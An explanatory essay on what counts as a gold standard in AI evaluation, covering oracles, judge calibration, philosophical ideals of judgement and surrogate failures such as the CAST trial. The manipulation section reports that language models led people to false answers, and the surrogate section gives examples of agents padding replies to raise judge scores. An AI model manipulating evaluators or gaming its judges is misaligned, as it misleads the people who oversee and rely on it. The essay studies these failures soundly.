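# What counts as a gold standard for AI model quality? Ideal judgements, practical references and their biases

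## What is being measured when a model is scored against a reference?

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system does its job. This is easy for some jobs, such as sorting a list, where the output is either right or wrong. Most of what people ask of language models is harder to evaluate. A summary, a piece of advice or a reply to an angry customer can be good in one respect and poor in another, and its quality can't be measured directly. Evaluators therefore compare the system's outputs with a reference, which is a judgement from another source that they treat as correct. They usually call the reference a gold standard when they treat it as free of error. A score measures how closely the outputs agree with the reference, so it measures quality only to the extent that the reference is accurate.

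### One reply and four verdicts

A broadband company uses an AI agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that her connection drops every evening. The agent apologises, tells her to restart the router and explains how to claim a credit on her bill. The company can assess this reply in several ways. A second language model can score it from 0 to 100 for a fraction of a cent. A senior support specialist can look up the account, think for ten minutes and give a score on the same scale. Or the company can wait to see whether the customer reports the same problem again within seven days.

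Best of all would be a reviewer who knew the state of her line, what she needed that week and how every other possible reply would have turned out. Nobody can hire that reviewer. The reviewer's verdict is the *ideal judgement*, written Y*: the verdict on an output that the evaluator would accept as final if anyone could obtain it. (What it would consist of is a hard question in its own right.)

The other terms describe what evaluators do without it. The *system* is what is being evaluated, here the agent's language model together with its prompt and tools, because a new prompt can change the replies even when the model stays the same. The *oracle*, Y, is the best reference that the evaluator collects and treats as correct, such as the specialist's score. A *surrogate*, S, is a cheaper measurement that stands in for a better one. The scoring language model is a *judge*, and judges' scores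 are the most common surrogate in AI evaluation.

A measurement is called an "oracle" because of the role it plays, whether or not it is accurate. The specialist's score is the oracle while the company uses it to check the judge. If the company decides that repeat contacts matter most, and asks whether specialists can predict them, the same score becomes a surrogate and the seven-day record becomes the oracle. That record is also imperfect, because a customer who gives up and changes provider doesn't come back, just like one whose problem was solved. An oracle can also be a model. Landesberg and Narayan used one OpenAI model as the oracle and another, about sixteen times cheaper, as the judge in their paper on Causal Judge Evaluation, a method for correcting a cheap judge with a small number of trusted labels.

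### Gold standards in medicine, oracles in software

Medicine took the phrase "gold standard" from finance. *The history and fate of the gold standard* (2015), an essay in *The Lancet*, finds the modern sense in a 1975 review of diagnostic criteria for liver disease, published a year before the United States removed the last reference to gold from its definition of the dollar. In 1982 Alvan Feinstein and Ralph Horwitz applied the phrase to randomised trials, meaning an ideal that researchers often could not reach, and argued for the substitutes. Ten years later P. Finbarr Duggan wanted to drop the phrase because it "smacks of dogma".

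Duggan had a point, because writers switch between a strict and a modest sense of "gold standard". In the strict sense, which *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives as the ideal, a gold standard correctly identifies everyone who has a disorder and everyone who does not. Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, define it more modestly as the best test available under reasonable conditions, and add that no perfect test exists in practice. The HTA Glossary, written for people who assess health technology, defines a *reference standard* as the benchmark for comparing other tests and lists "gold standard" as a synonym, without mentioning quality. Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, attributes some of the confusion to the Olympic Games, because people associate "gold" with the winner's medal when the phrase refers to the recognised exemplar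 in a field.

Treating a gold standard as infallible distorts the scores of anything tested against it. To validate a short questionnaire about drinking, researchers give it to people who also take the gold standard test, then count true and false positives. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* explains that this count assumes the gold standard is always right. If the questionnaire correctly identifies a problem drinker whom the longer test missed, the researchers record a false positive. A new test therefore cannot score better than the reference, however good it is. The same holds for an AI agent that finds a better answer than the specialist had in mind.

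Software testers face a similar problem. They can feed a program thousands of inputs automatically, but each output still has to be judged right or wrong. The procedure for doing this is called a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues trace to William Howden's 1978 work in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They also define a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer but which, they concede, nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. It is the counterpart to Y*, and it lets them define precisely how real oracles fall short. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. Real oracles cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

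*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the oracle that reliably tells you whether a program passed a myth. Relying on a real oracle leads to two kinds of mistake: misses, where a faulty program passes, and false alarms, where a sound one fails. The article therefore defines an oracle more weakly, as a tool that *helps* the tester decide, and this definition should also be used for AI.

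### Noise and bias

The broadband company's specialists also make mistakes. *Noise* is error that varies at random from one label to the next, as when a specialist is tired or misreads a line, and it averages out over many labels. *Bias* is error in the same direction each time, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. Suppose the specialists like a courteous tone and score every reply 5 points too high, so an agent whose replies deserve 73 on average gets 78. If individual scores also vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error (the typical random error of the average) is 20 divided by the square root of the number of labels.

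| Labels | Standard error | 95% interval around an estimate of 78 | Chance that such an interval contains 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 70.2 to 85.8 | 76% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 74.1 to 81.9 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 77.6 to 78.4 | practically zero |

With 10,000 labels, the company's estimate is very precise but wrong. The interval accounts only for noise, so it narrows around 78 and excludes the true value. The extra spending also improves accuracy very little. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 reduces the typical total error from 5.4 points to 5.0.

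Asking the same oracle again runs into the same limit. Barr and colleagues describe probabilistic oracles, which may give different verdicts on the same case. If such an oracle is even slightly more likely to give the right verdict than a wrong one on a given case, a tester can ask it many times and become as confident as she likes. But if it is more likely to give a wrong verdict, repetition makes her confident of a mistake.

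Agreement between experts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compares language models' diagnoses with a gold standard from three senior intensive-care doctors. The doctors worked independently, without seeing the models' answers, and a wider team settled their disagreements. Their agreement on the main diagnosis reached a kappa of 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study takes this as confirmation that its gold standard is reliable and stable. The kappa is good evidence of low noise, but it cannot exclude an error that three doctors with similar training, reading the same records, would all make.

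Cardoso and colleagues are stricter about a very similar figure. In a study they describe, three orthodontists sorted scans of a seam in the palate into stages of maturity, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.93. Cardoso and colleagues still won't call these ratings a gold standard until someone compares the scans with the tissue itself, because a seam may be present even when the scan doesn't show it.

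### The two gaps

The company cannot pay a specialist to read every reply, so it uses the judge and corrects it. It takes some replies that both the judge and a specialist have scored and works out how one scale maps onto the other. If replies that the judge marks at 90 get 80 from specialists on average, the rule turns a 90 into an 80. Fitting this rule is *calibration*. Call the rule f, so that f(S) is the judge's corrected score, and write E[ ] for the average over all the replies the agent would send. The company reports E[f(S)] and would like to know E[Y*]. Its total error splits in two:

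E[Y*] − E[f(S)] = (E[Y*] − E[Y]) + (E[Y] − E[f(S)])

This only subtracts E[Y] and adds it back, but it separates an error that the company can look for from one that it cannot. Suppose the corrected judge averages 80, the specialists who serve as the oracle would average 78, and the ideal reviewer would average 73. The total error of −7 is then the sum of −2 between the oracle and the corrected judge (78 − 80) and −5 between the ideal judgement and the oracle (73 − 78).

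The company can detect the 2-point gap by paying specialists to score a random sample of this agent's replies and averaging the differences Y − f(S). If the differences have a standard deviation of 15, 100 labels give a standard error of 1.5, which is too large to detect a gap of 2 reliably. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to 0.75, which is small enough. The sample has to come from the agent under evaluation, because a calibration learned on one agent's replies may be wrong for another's. Evaluators say that a calibration *transports* when it stays right on average for the new system.

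No such check exists for the 5 points, because it would need a sample of ideal judgements and there are none. More specialist labels would only make the 78 more precise. The company could assemble a better oracle, perhaps a panel with two hours for each reply, and the panel might arrive at 75. That would reveal 3 of the 5 points, but the panel would then be the oracle, with its own gap from ideal judgement. Medicine can sometimes check its reference against physical evidence, which a reply to a customer doesn't provide. Cardoso and colleagues accept a type of X-ray scan as the gold standard for decay between the back teeth because examination of the enamel under a microscope has confirmed its accuracy.

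The two gaps can also have opposite signs. Suppose another agent deserves 80, specialists would give it 75, and the corrected judge reports 80. The company finds the judge 5 points above its specialists and correctly recalibrates it to match them. This lowers the reported score to 75, which is 5 points below what the agent deserves.

### The bridge assumption

Evaluators usually assume that the first gap is zero, often without mentioning it. Landesberg and Narayan state this explicitly as assumption A0, the *bridge assumption*, which is E[Y* | X, A] = E[Y | X, A], where X is the customer's message and A is the agent's reply. This means that for any given message and reply, the oracle's verdict equals the ideal one on average. Single specialists may still err, provided that their errors on that reply cancel out.

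This condition is strong because it holds for each reply. It therefore covers every agent at once, since two agents facing the same customers differ only in the replies they send. For a single agent, it would be enough for the overall averages to match, but this weaker condition can hold for one agent and fail for another. If specialists overrate long replies and underrate short ones, their errors could cancel out for an agent that sends both kinds, yet they could rate an agent that sends only long replies much too highly.

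Landesberg and Narayan call the bridge assumption a governance question outside their statistical framework. They write that choosing an oracle requires domain knowledge and audits of construct validity, which check whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Statistics cannot make this choice. For example, if the broadband company's specialists mark by company policy, they might give a courteous refusal of a refund 95, while a consumer regulator might give the same reply 40. Thousands of labels from each would make both averages very precise but would not determine whose judgement should count.

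The company could make the assumption true by definition, by declaring that quality means the average of its specialists' scores. Barr and colleagues allow for a similar philosophical view, in which a human oracle can be fully correct because correctness becomes a subjective human assessment. This definition would remove the first gap, but no one could then say that the specialists, as a group, got a reply wrong.

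### Levels and rankings

How much an undetected bias matters depends on what the company wants to claim. A *level claim* is about how good a system is, for example that an agent averages 78. A *ranking claim* is that one system is better than another. If the company launches any agent that scores at least 75, it needs an accurate level, because the 5 points added by generous scoring would lead it to launch an agent that should have scored 73.

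A ranking can still be correct despite the same bias. Suppose the specialists give agent A an average of 78 and agent B 75. If they are 5 points too generous to both, the true averages are 73 and 70, and A still leads by 3 because the bias cancels. The ranking can be wrong if the specialists favour one agent more than the other. If A gains 8 undeserved points from its warmer manner and B gains 3, the ideal reviewer would give A 70 and B 72, and the company has picked the worse agent. The order reverses whenever bias favours the apparent winner over the other agent by more than its measured lead, as it does here by 5 points against a lead of 3.

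A ranking claim therefore needs a weaker assumption than the bridge assumption. The oracle can be wrong about both agents, as long as its error is nearly the same for each. This is fairly plausible for two versions of one agent that differ in a line of the prompt, but much less so for a chatty agent and a terse one from different developers.

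## What would the ideal judgement be, and is there only one?

The ideal reviewer of the broadband reply knows everything relevant and has unlimited time, but there are three accounts of what would make that reviewer's verdict correct. On the *factual* account, a verdict is correct because it matches a fact that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as whether the customer's line has a fault. On the *deliberative* account, it is correct because a certain person or group would reach it after thinking well with good information. On the *plural* account, different people hold different acceptable verdicts, and the ideal judgement is the whole spread of them.

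The choice of target affects how an evaluator should spend money. If the target is a fact, she should pay for evidence, such as an engineer's visit to the line. If it is the outcome of deliberation, she should give her raters more time and information. If it is a spread of views, she should ask a wider range of people and keep their answers separate.

### Facts that are hard to reach

In some cases Y* is the truth, and every expert may be wrong about it. A patient either has a blood clot in her lung or doesn't, whatever her doctors think. A proof is either valid or invalid, even if specialists need a year to check it.

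Forecasts are less simple because the ideal judgement depends on what the judge is assumed to know. Suppose a system puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the day stays dry. An ideal judge who knew the future would have said 0%, so the system missed by 70 points. An ideal judge who knew only what anyone could measure today might also have said 70%, in which case the system was exactly right. The evaluator has to choose between these two judges, and weather records can't determine which one to use.

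Advice raises the same problem, because the ideal reviewer of the broadband reply knows how every other possible reply would have turned out. If restarting the router wipes the customer's saved settings, this reviewer marks the agent down for bad luck that no agent could have foreseen. A company that wants to reward sensible decisions should define Y* by what the agent could have known at the time. Luck mostly averages out over thousands of replies, so the choice of definition matters most when judging a single reply.

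### An ideal observer or a better-informed self

Many judgements have no such fact behind them, or none that people agree on. Philosophers have tried to define the correct verdict as the one an imaginary judge would reach. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) analyses moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, Firth's observer knows all nonmoral facts, can imagine them all vividly ("omnipercipience"), is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The restriction to nonmoral facts avoids circularity, since an observer defined as knowing what is right couldn't help to define it.

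Each trait attributed to the ideal judge needs a defence. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge should be passionate rather than dispassionate, because passion motivates action. This choice could change scores. If a customer writes that her father has died and she needs to close his account, a dispassionate judge might prefer the quickest complete answer, while a passionate judge might prefer a slower, warmer one.

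Firth's observer is impartial, so in a dispute over a refund she would weigh the company's interests as well as the customer's. *Full-information theories* ask a narrower question, namely what is good for one particular person. Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986) developed well-known versions. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches Railton's by repairing simpler ones:

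- Something is good for me if I desire it. This fails because I may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects.
- Something is good for me if I would desire it with full information about it. This fails because I may not understand the information, or may not know what the thing is like to experience.
- Something is good for me if I would desire it after understanding and experiencing every life open to me, and reasoning well about means and ends. By now the informed person may be too different from me. A labourer's informed self might love proving theorems, which has little bearing on a good life for the labourer.
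- Something is good for me if my informed self, thinking about my actual situation, would want me to want it. This is Railton's version.

Railton's version suits personal advice, because the informed self judges on behalf of the person as she is. But Shemmer notes that the informed self needs some standard for adapting her own wishes to someone else's circumstances. Telling the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting a person's well-being, which is what the theory is meant to define.

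In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a procedure that needs no perfect judge. A person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a state Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. The broadband company's specialists could do this by writing a scoring guide, applying it to fifty replies, and revising either the guide or the scores wherever the two conflict. However, two panels that start from different judgements may end up with different guides and scores, even if each panel's guide fits its own scores perfectly.

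### Can one adviser compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs his argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. The fully informed adviser must judge every possible life without error.
2. Some of what matters about a life can be learnt only by living it.
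3. The adviser must therefore live all the lives, either remembering the earlier ones or forgetting them each time.
4. If she remembers them, she can't experience the later lives as the person would. Someone who has lived in ten cities can't know village life as a villager who never left knows it.
5. If she forgets them, she judges the lives at different times and from different points of view, and these judgements may conflict.
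6. So there is no single fully informed verdict.

Gwern rejects premise 1, arguing that any judge following any moral system will err in some sufficiently difficult case, so demanding perfection would rule out every moral theory. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern discusses, also accepts a rough ranking, which his idealised judge builds by comparing lives two at a time. Anton Tupa disputes premise 2 and doubts that knowing what something is like matters much for evaluating it.

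A commenter on Gwern's essay accepts that a person's informed selves may disagree, but concludes only that some lives can't be compared, just as a good definition of baldness needn't classify every head. This seems the best reply for AI evaluation. Another commenter observes that a day with a good book is clearly better than a day of beatings by angry baboons, and a few incomparable pairs don't cast doubt on that. Scores from 0 to 100 are more doubtful, because they put every pair in order, including those that can't be compared.

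Connie Rosati (1995) raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One assumes that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. To understand all her options, her adviser needs feelings that she may lack, and these feelings may lead the adviser to want things the person doesn't care about. In Norlin's example, a woman upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand the harm, but the woman has no empathy and may not care what such an adviser wants.

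Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are part of what moves her, so a woman who would like to be kinder already has a reason to listen. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself is unsure how strong the objection is. An adviser may have enough authority if she addresses the concerns that made the person seek a wider view.

Rosati also objects that the adviser is incoherent. Suppose someone must decide whether to live attentively towards other people or to ignore their feelings. Each life would give her different sensibilities. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that both objections apply only to theories that require *all* the information. A theory that requires everything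 the person is capable of knowing may avoid them.

This weaker standard is enough for most evaluations, since comparing two replies about a router doesn't require experience of two different lives. The objections matter more when an output may change who the user becomes. If a system advises someone to have children, she may be grateful for the answer after becoming a parent, even if she would have rated it poorly before.

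### Versions written for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, but only where these extrapolated wishes agree. As a definition of Y*, this would leave many outputs without a score, because on many questions the wishes might never agree. But the proposal is mainly meant to help an AI find out what is good, and a method for doing that can still be useful despite errors that would make a definition wrong. Sobel's first premise therefore counts less against it. In one later variant, the AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and lets them vote and bargain.

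Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described an AI that treats a person's present opinion as evidence of what she would conclude after idealised deliberation. The AI allows for the ways real deliberation goes wrong and acts on its best guess about the ideal conclusion. This resembles calibrating a cheap judge, except that the AI is correcting towards Y* itself and has no labelled examples of Y*. Christiano concedes that nobody has defined the ideal process.

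*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) has the same gap. It calls Y* the "idealized deliberation oracle" without specifying who deliberates, for how long or with what help. Its bridge assumption also compares E[Y* | X, A] with the oracle's average, so if ideal verdicts differ from person to person, the formula averages them into one number before the evaluator collects any data.

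### When advice becomes manipulation

People who deliberate usually take advice, and an AI can now give it. In *Import AI 414*, Clark reports an experiment in which language models, in particular Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers. A change of mind after advice is therefore weak evidence that the new opinion is better. Suppose two panels each first score a reply at 75, then one AI adviser persuades its panel to raise the score to 85 and another persuades its panel to lower it to 60. Both panels have thought for longer and heard more arguments, but at least one has moved away from Y*.

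Christiano's answer is to give each person an AI that knows as much as the manipulator does. If this AI can predict that a message would raise any panel's score by 10 points however good or bad the reply was, it can discount those 10 points. In discussion with him, Wei Dai raised a harder case, in which the manipulation looks like an ordinary conversation about philosophy. The defending AI can see that the conversation pushes the person towards a conclusion. But to tell whether it does so with a trick or a sound argument, the AI would have to know what good philosophical reasoning is, and philosophers disagree about that.

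Shemmer's work on informed selves suggests a partial safeguard. He holds that an informed self should give only advice she could in principle justify to someone the actual person has good reason to trust, and that advice without such a justification becomes an imposition. An evaluator could apply this by having the adviser write down its reasons and having other reviewers check them later, without the adviser present. This would catch flattery and pressure, but it might miss true statements chosen to mislead.

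Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, would let AI help people explore an ethical question but leave them to justify the answer. Even then, an adviser can steer a panel by choosing what to bring up, so suggestions should come from more than one source. These precautions are useful, but the deliberative account is still circular, because an evaluator wanted Y* to find out which changes of mind are improvements, and she has to know that already to tell good advice from manipulation.

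### Several legitimate verdicts

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), argued against the belief that each example has one correct label and that disagreement between annotators is a sign of bad work. Barbara Plank, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), gave this disagreement its current name, human label variation, and argued that it affects how researchers should collect data, train models and evaluate them. Label variation differs from noise because it doesn't average out. If 60% of people prefer one answer, asking 10,000 of them gives a precise estimate of that share, but the other 40% still disagree.

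Single labels remain common even where researchers expect disagreement. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, compare people and models at classifying evaluative language in TED talks, a task they call highly subjective. Their gold standard is one senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences, though they added an "Ambiguous" category to see which classes are hard to separate. They cite an earlier study of book reviews in which annotators who disagreed gave plausible reasons for their choices. When annotators can reasonably disagree like this, a model's score against one researcher's labels measures how well it reproduces that researcher's reading.

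Averaging people's ratings discards the differences between their preferences. Suppose a new novelist asks an AI system what is wrong with her opening chapter, and 100 people who have asked similar questions rate the possible answers. Sixty want a blunt answer and forty want a gentle one.

| What the system does | Average from the 60 who want bluntness | Average from the 40 who want gentleness | Overall average |
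|---|---|---|---|
| Always blunt | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Always gentle | 50 | 80 | 62 |
| Always a mild compromise | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Blunt at random 60% of the time, otherwise gentle | 74 | 56 | 66.8 |
| Blunt or gentle, as each person prefers | 90 | 80 | 86 |

If the evaluator looks only at the first two averages, she concludes that blunt answers are better by 8 points. Those averages don't show that 40 people would each have gained 40 points from a gentle answer. The compromise has the highest average of any single answer, although neither group likes it best. The largest gain comes from finding out what each person wants, but a reference that stores one average per answer gives the developer no reason to do so.

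*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can respond to such differences. It can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt the perspective a user asks for, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. The table shows that these aims can conflict. The random system matches the population's 60/40 split exactly but still does worse than constant bluntness, because it often gives people the style they dislike.

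The plural account also needs a rule for which views to include. If some raters mark the novelist's answer down because they wrongly think it misquotes her chapter, their scores are mistakes, and the evaluator should correct them. The evaluator therefore has to decide which views are legitimate before counting them, by checking facts and perhaps through some deliberation.

### A medical answer, a poem and a contested summary

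A man of 70 with early prostate cancer asks an AI system whether to have surgery. The system's statements about survival and side effects are right or wrong, so the factual account covers them. Whether surgery is the better choice for him also depends on how he weighs the risk of incontinence against the worry of living with an untreated tumour. Railton's question applies here, and other patients' preferences are at most a clue to his. How bluntly the system should deliver the news varies from patient to patient. An oncologist who gives the whole answer 80 out of 100 combines all three judgements in one number, though her training makes her an authority mainly on the facts.

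For a poem, the facts settle little beyond whether a requested sonnet has fourteen lines. Kawall notes that ideal-observer accounts of aesthetic properties are quite common. David Hume gave a famous one in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where the standard is the joint verdict of practised, perceptive and unprejudiced judges. Such deliberation can correct some verdicts, such as when a reader mistakes a deliberately broken rhythm for incompetence. But Hume accepted that equally good judges would still differ with age and temperament, and suggested that a reader might favour Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A single score for the poem would hide these differences, which would remain even among his ideal judges.

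Anyone can check whether a summary of a parliamentary debate on rent control reports the vote correctly, but people will disagree more about which arguments deserve space. Suppose 60% of raters support rent control and give one summary 90, while opponents give it 40. Both groups give a second summary 68. The first summary has the higher average, 70 to 68, but would have the lower one if opponents were the majority. If an evaluator instead scores each summary by the lower of its two group averages, the second wins 68 to 40, whatever the proportion of supporters. This rule is easier to defend for a summary meant to inform both sides, but choosing it is a decision about fairness that the ratings alone can't justify.

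### What makes one oracle higher than another?

When the target is a fact, it makes sense to rank oracles by how close their verdicts are to the truth, with the specialist above the cheap judge, a panel above the specialist and Y* at the top. Even then, the order can be unclear, because one oracle may have a smaller average error while another makes fewer disastrous errors.

If no independent fact makes a verdict correct, the reason for seeking a more considered judgement is less clear. The comments on Gwern's essay quote a 2005 argument by the philosopher David Enoch about a watch. Charging the watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery may cause a wrong reading. If the reading determined the time, every reading would be right and charging the battery would improve nothing. Likewise, if a panel's conclusion determines which verdict is correct,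 the evaluator can't justify two more hours of deliberation by saying that they bring the panel closer to the correct verdict.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* points to a partial answer. People can make mistakes by the standard of what they already value. For example, a specialist who wants the connection fixed but recommends the wrong cable would withdraw her score once she saw the fault log. So one oracle is higher than another if the second would accept the first's verdict after learning what the first knew. Beyond corrections of this kind, Carlsmith thinks people can choose how much authority to give various processes and imagined judges, and he doubts that idealisation picks out a privileged standard.

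Oracles can also be partially ordered by the information they have. Landesberg and Narayan draw on a theorem from statistics by David Blackwell, which implies that a source of information is at least as useful as any degraded copy of it, whatever the decision. A panel that sees the specialist's notes as well as the fault log is therefore at least as well placed to judge as the specialist under any definition of quality, if it uses the extra information sensibly. Most pairs of oracles can't be ranked this way. For example, neither the specialist nor the customer ranks above the other, because the specialist knows the network and the customer knows what she needed that week.

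### Who should choose whose judgement counts?

When no ranking of the ideals settles which one to use, someone has to choose, and an evaluator makes that choice by recruiting raters. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, in which broad participation, meaningful deliberation and equality of contribution trade off against one another. The same trilemma applies to choosing raters. A panel of six experts can deliberate for a day but leaves out almost everyone. A survey of 10,000 users includes many people and weights them equally, but few will think for long.

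AI may ease this trade-off. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández) examines the idea of deliberative democracy embedded in Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. The tool drafts statements that members of a group may be able to agree on, so it could help far more people deliberate than human mediators can. But a group that uses it to define good answers lets the tool's designers influence what counts as agreement. If the group is evaluating Google DeepMind's own models, the company also has a stake in the result.

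The people whom a bad answer would harm have the best claim to a say in how it is judged. Advice to the man with cancer should be judged by his own priorities, within the medical facts. Customers should help decide what makes a good broadband reply, even if the company decides which refunds it will pay. The rent-control summary needs raters from both sides of the debate. The evaluator should also choose whose judgement to use before she sees any scores, because when two oracles disagree about which system is better, a developer who has seen both results can pick the more favourable one. Rivelli argues that human accountability for such choices is essential, so anyone who publishes an evaluation should at least name who selected the raters and explain why they chose those people.

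## How can a surrogate that correlates with quality still give the wrong answer?

An evaluator who has chosen whose judgement counts still can't collect that judgement for every reply, so she scores most replies with a surrogate. A surrogate can track quality well in past data and still favour the worse of two systems. Its correlation with the oracle, which evaluators usually cite in its defence, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The best-known case comes from medicine, where the mistake led to deaths.

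### The heart-drug trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats also prevented deaths. The surrogate was the number of extra beats recorded by a portable heart monitor, and the outcome that mattered was death.

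*Preliminary report* (1989) describes a trial in which investigators recruited 2,309 patients and looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Only the 1,727 patients for whom they found one were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. This design favoured the surrogate, because a drug had already reduced the extra beats of everyone in the comparison.

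After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators then tested moricizine in a second trial, which they also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks on moricizine and little chance of a long-term benefit.

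Extra heartbeats are a risk factor for sudden death, so counting them helps predict which patients are in danger. But the count doesn't necessarily show whether a drug has made patients safer, because the drug can lower the count and do harm in some other way.

The trial's result is also easy to apply too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors were wrong to extend it to many other heart conditions, because the trial covered only patients between six days and two years after a heart attack. Evidence for or against a surrogate comes from particular patients and treatments, and may not hold for others.

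### Prentice's criterion

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, the statistician Ross Prentice (1989) proposed that a test of whether treatments differ on a surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. This was stricter than the standard used by some of his colleagues, who accepted a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the true outcome.

To guarantee this, the surrogate has to capture everything about the treatment that affects the outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Leaving out Prentice's notation for events over time, his criterion is:

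P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In words, once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome. Prentice added that S must also predict Y. Without this condition, urine colour would satisfy the equation for a drug that changed it but had no effect on survival. A test based on colour would then find a difference between treatments even though survival was the same.

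In AI evaluation, Z is the system. Suppose a judge gives a score of 80 to some replies from agent A and some from agent B. Prentice's criterion requires that, at this and every other score, the same share of users be satisfied with A's replies as with B's. If a larger share is satisfied with A's replies at the same score, the score misses some aspect of quality that differs between the agents.

The heart drugs failed this test. If the count of extra beats had captured all of the drugs' effects on survival, and fewer extra beats meant less danger, then patients on the drugs should have died less often than patients on placebo. They died more than twice as often, so the drugs must have affected survival in a way that the count didn't reflect.

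Whether a surrogate meets the criterion depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a judge that checks facts carefully may be a good surrogate for comparing two agents that search different databases, but a poor one for comparing two versions of an agent that differ in tone. A developer who describes a judge as "validated" should therefore say which comparisons the validation covered.

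Even a sensible surrogate can have trouble meeting the criterion. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer to evaluate screening programmes, because deaths take much longer to count. If doctors define "advanced" too narrowly, some women outside the category will still die of the disease, and screening may change how many. If they define it too broadly, the category includes both mild and severe cases, and screened women in it may have better prospects than unscreened women. A judge that only approves or rejects replies has a similar problem, because its approved replies range from adequate to excellent and two agents can differ a lot within that range.

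### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the worst case the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when a surrogate meets one of several formal criteria, including the criterion for a "statistical surrogate", the usual name for one that satisfies Prentice's equation. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) adds that neither a strong correlation nor knowing that the surrogate has a positive causal effect on the outcome rules out the paradox.

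Averaging a surrogate's scores can rank two agents wrongly even when users are more often satisfied with higher-scoring replies. Suppose that 10% of users are satisfied with replies that score 40, 70% with replies that score 60 and 80% with replies that score 90, whichever agent wrote them. Agent A always scores 60. Agent B scores 40 half the time and 90 the other half. B has the higher average score, 65 to 60, but it satisfies only 45% of users, compared with 70% for A. Calibrating each score to its satisfaction rate before averaging avoids this error.

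Other versions are harder to repair. Tyler VanderWeele (2013) traced the paradox to three causes, which all have counterparts in AI evaluation:

- *The treatment affects the outcome without going through the surrogate.* A new prompt makes the broadband agent friendlier, which the judge rewards. It also makes the agent promise refunds that the company won't pay, which the judge can't see.
- *Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome.* Easy questions lead to high scores and satisfied customers. An agent that raises its scores by padding its replies doesn't make the questions any easier.
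- *The treatment changes the surrogate for the wrong people.* Suppose longer explanations help most customers but annoy network engineers. An agent that writes longer replies only to engineers will raise the average length and lower satisfaction.

A randomised experiment doesn't remove the second cause. As Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, randomising treatments makes the treatment groups comparable but doesn't randomise the surrogate. Even if the broadband company randomly assigns customers to agents, high-scoring and low-scoring replies within each group will still go to customers with different problems.

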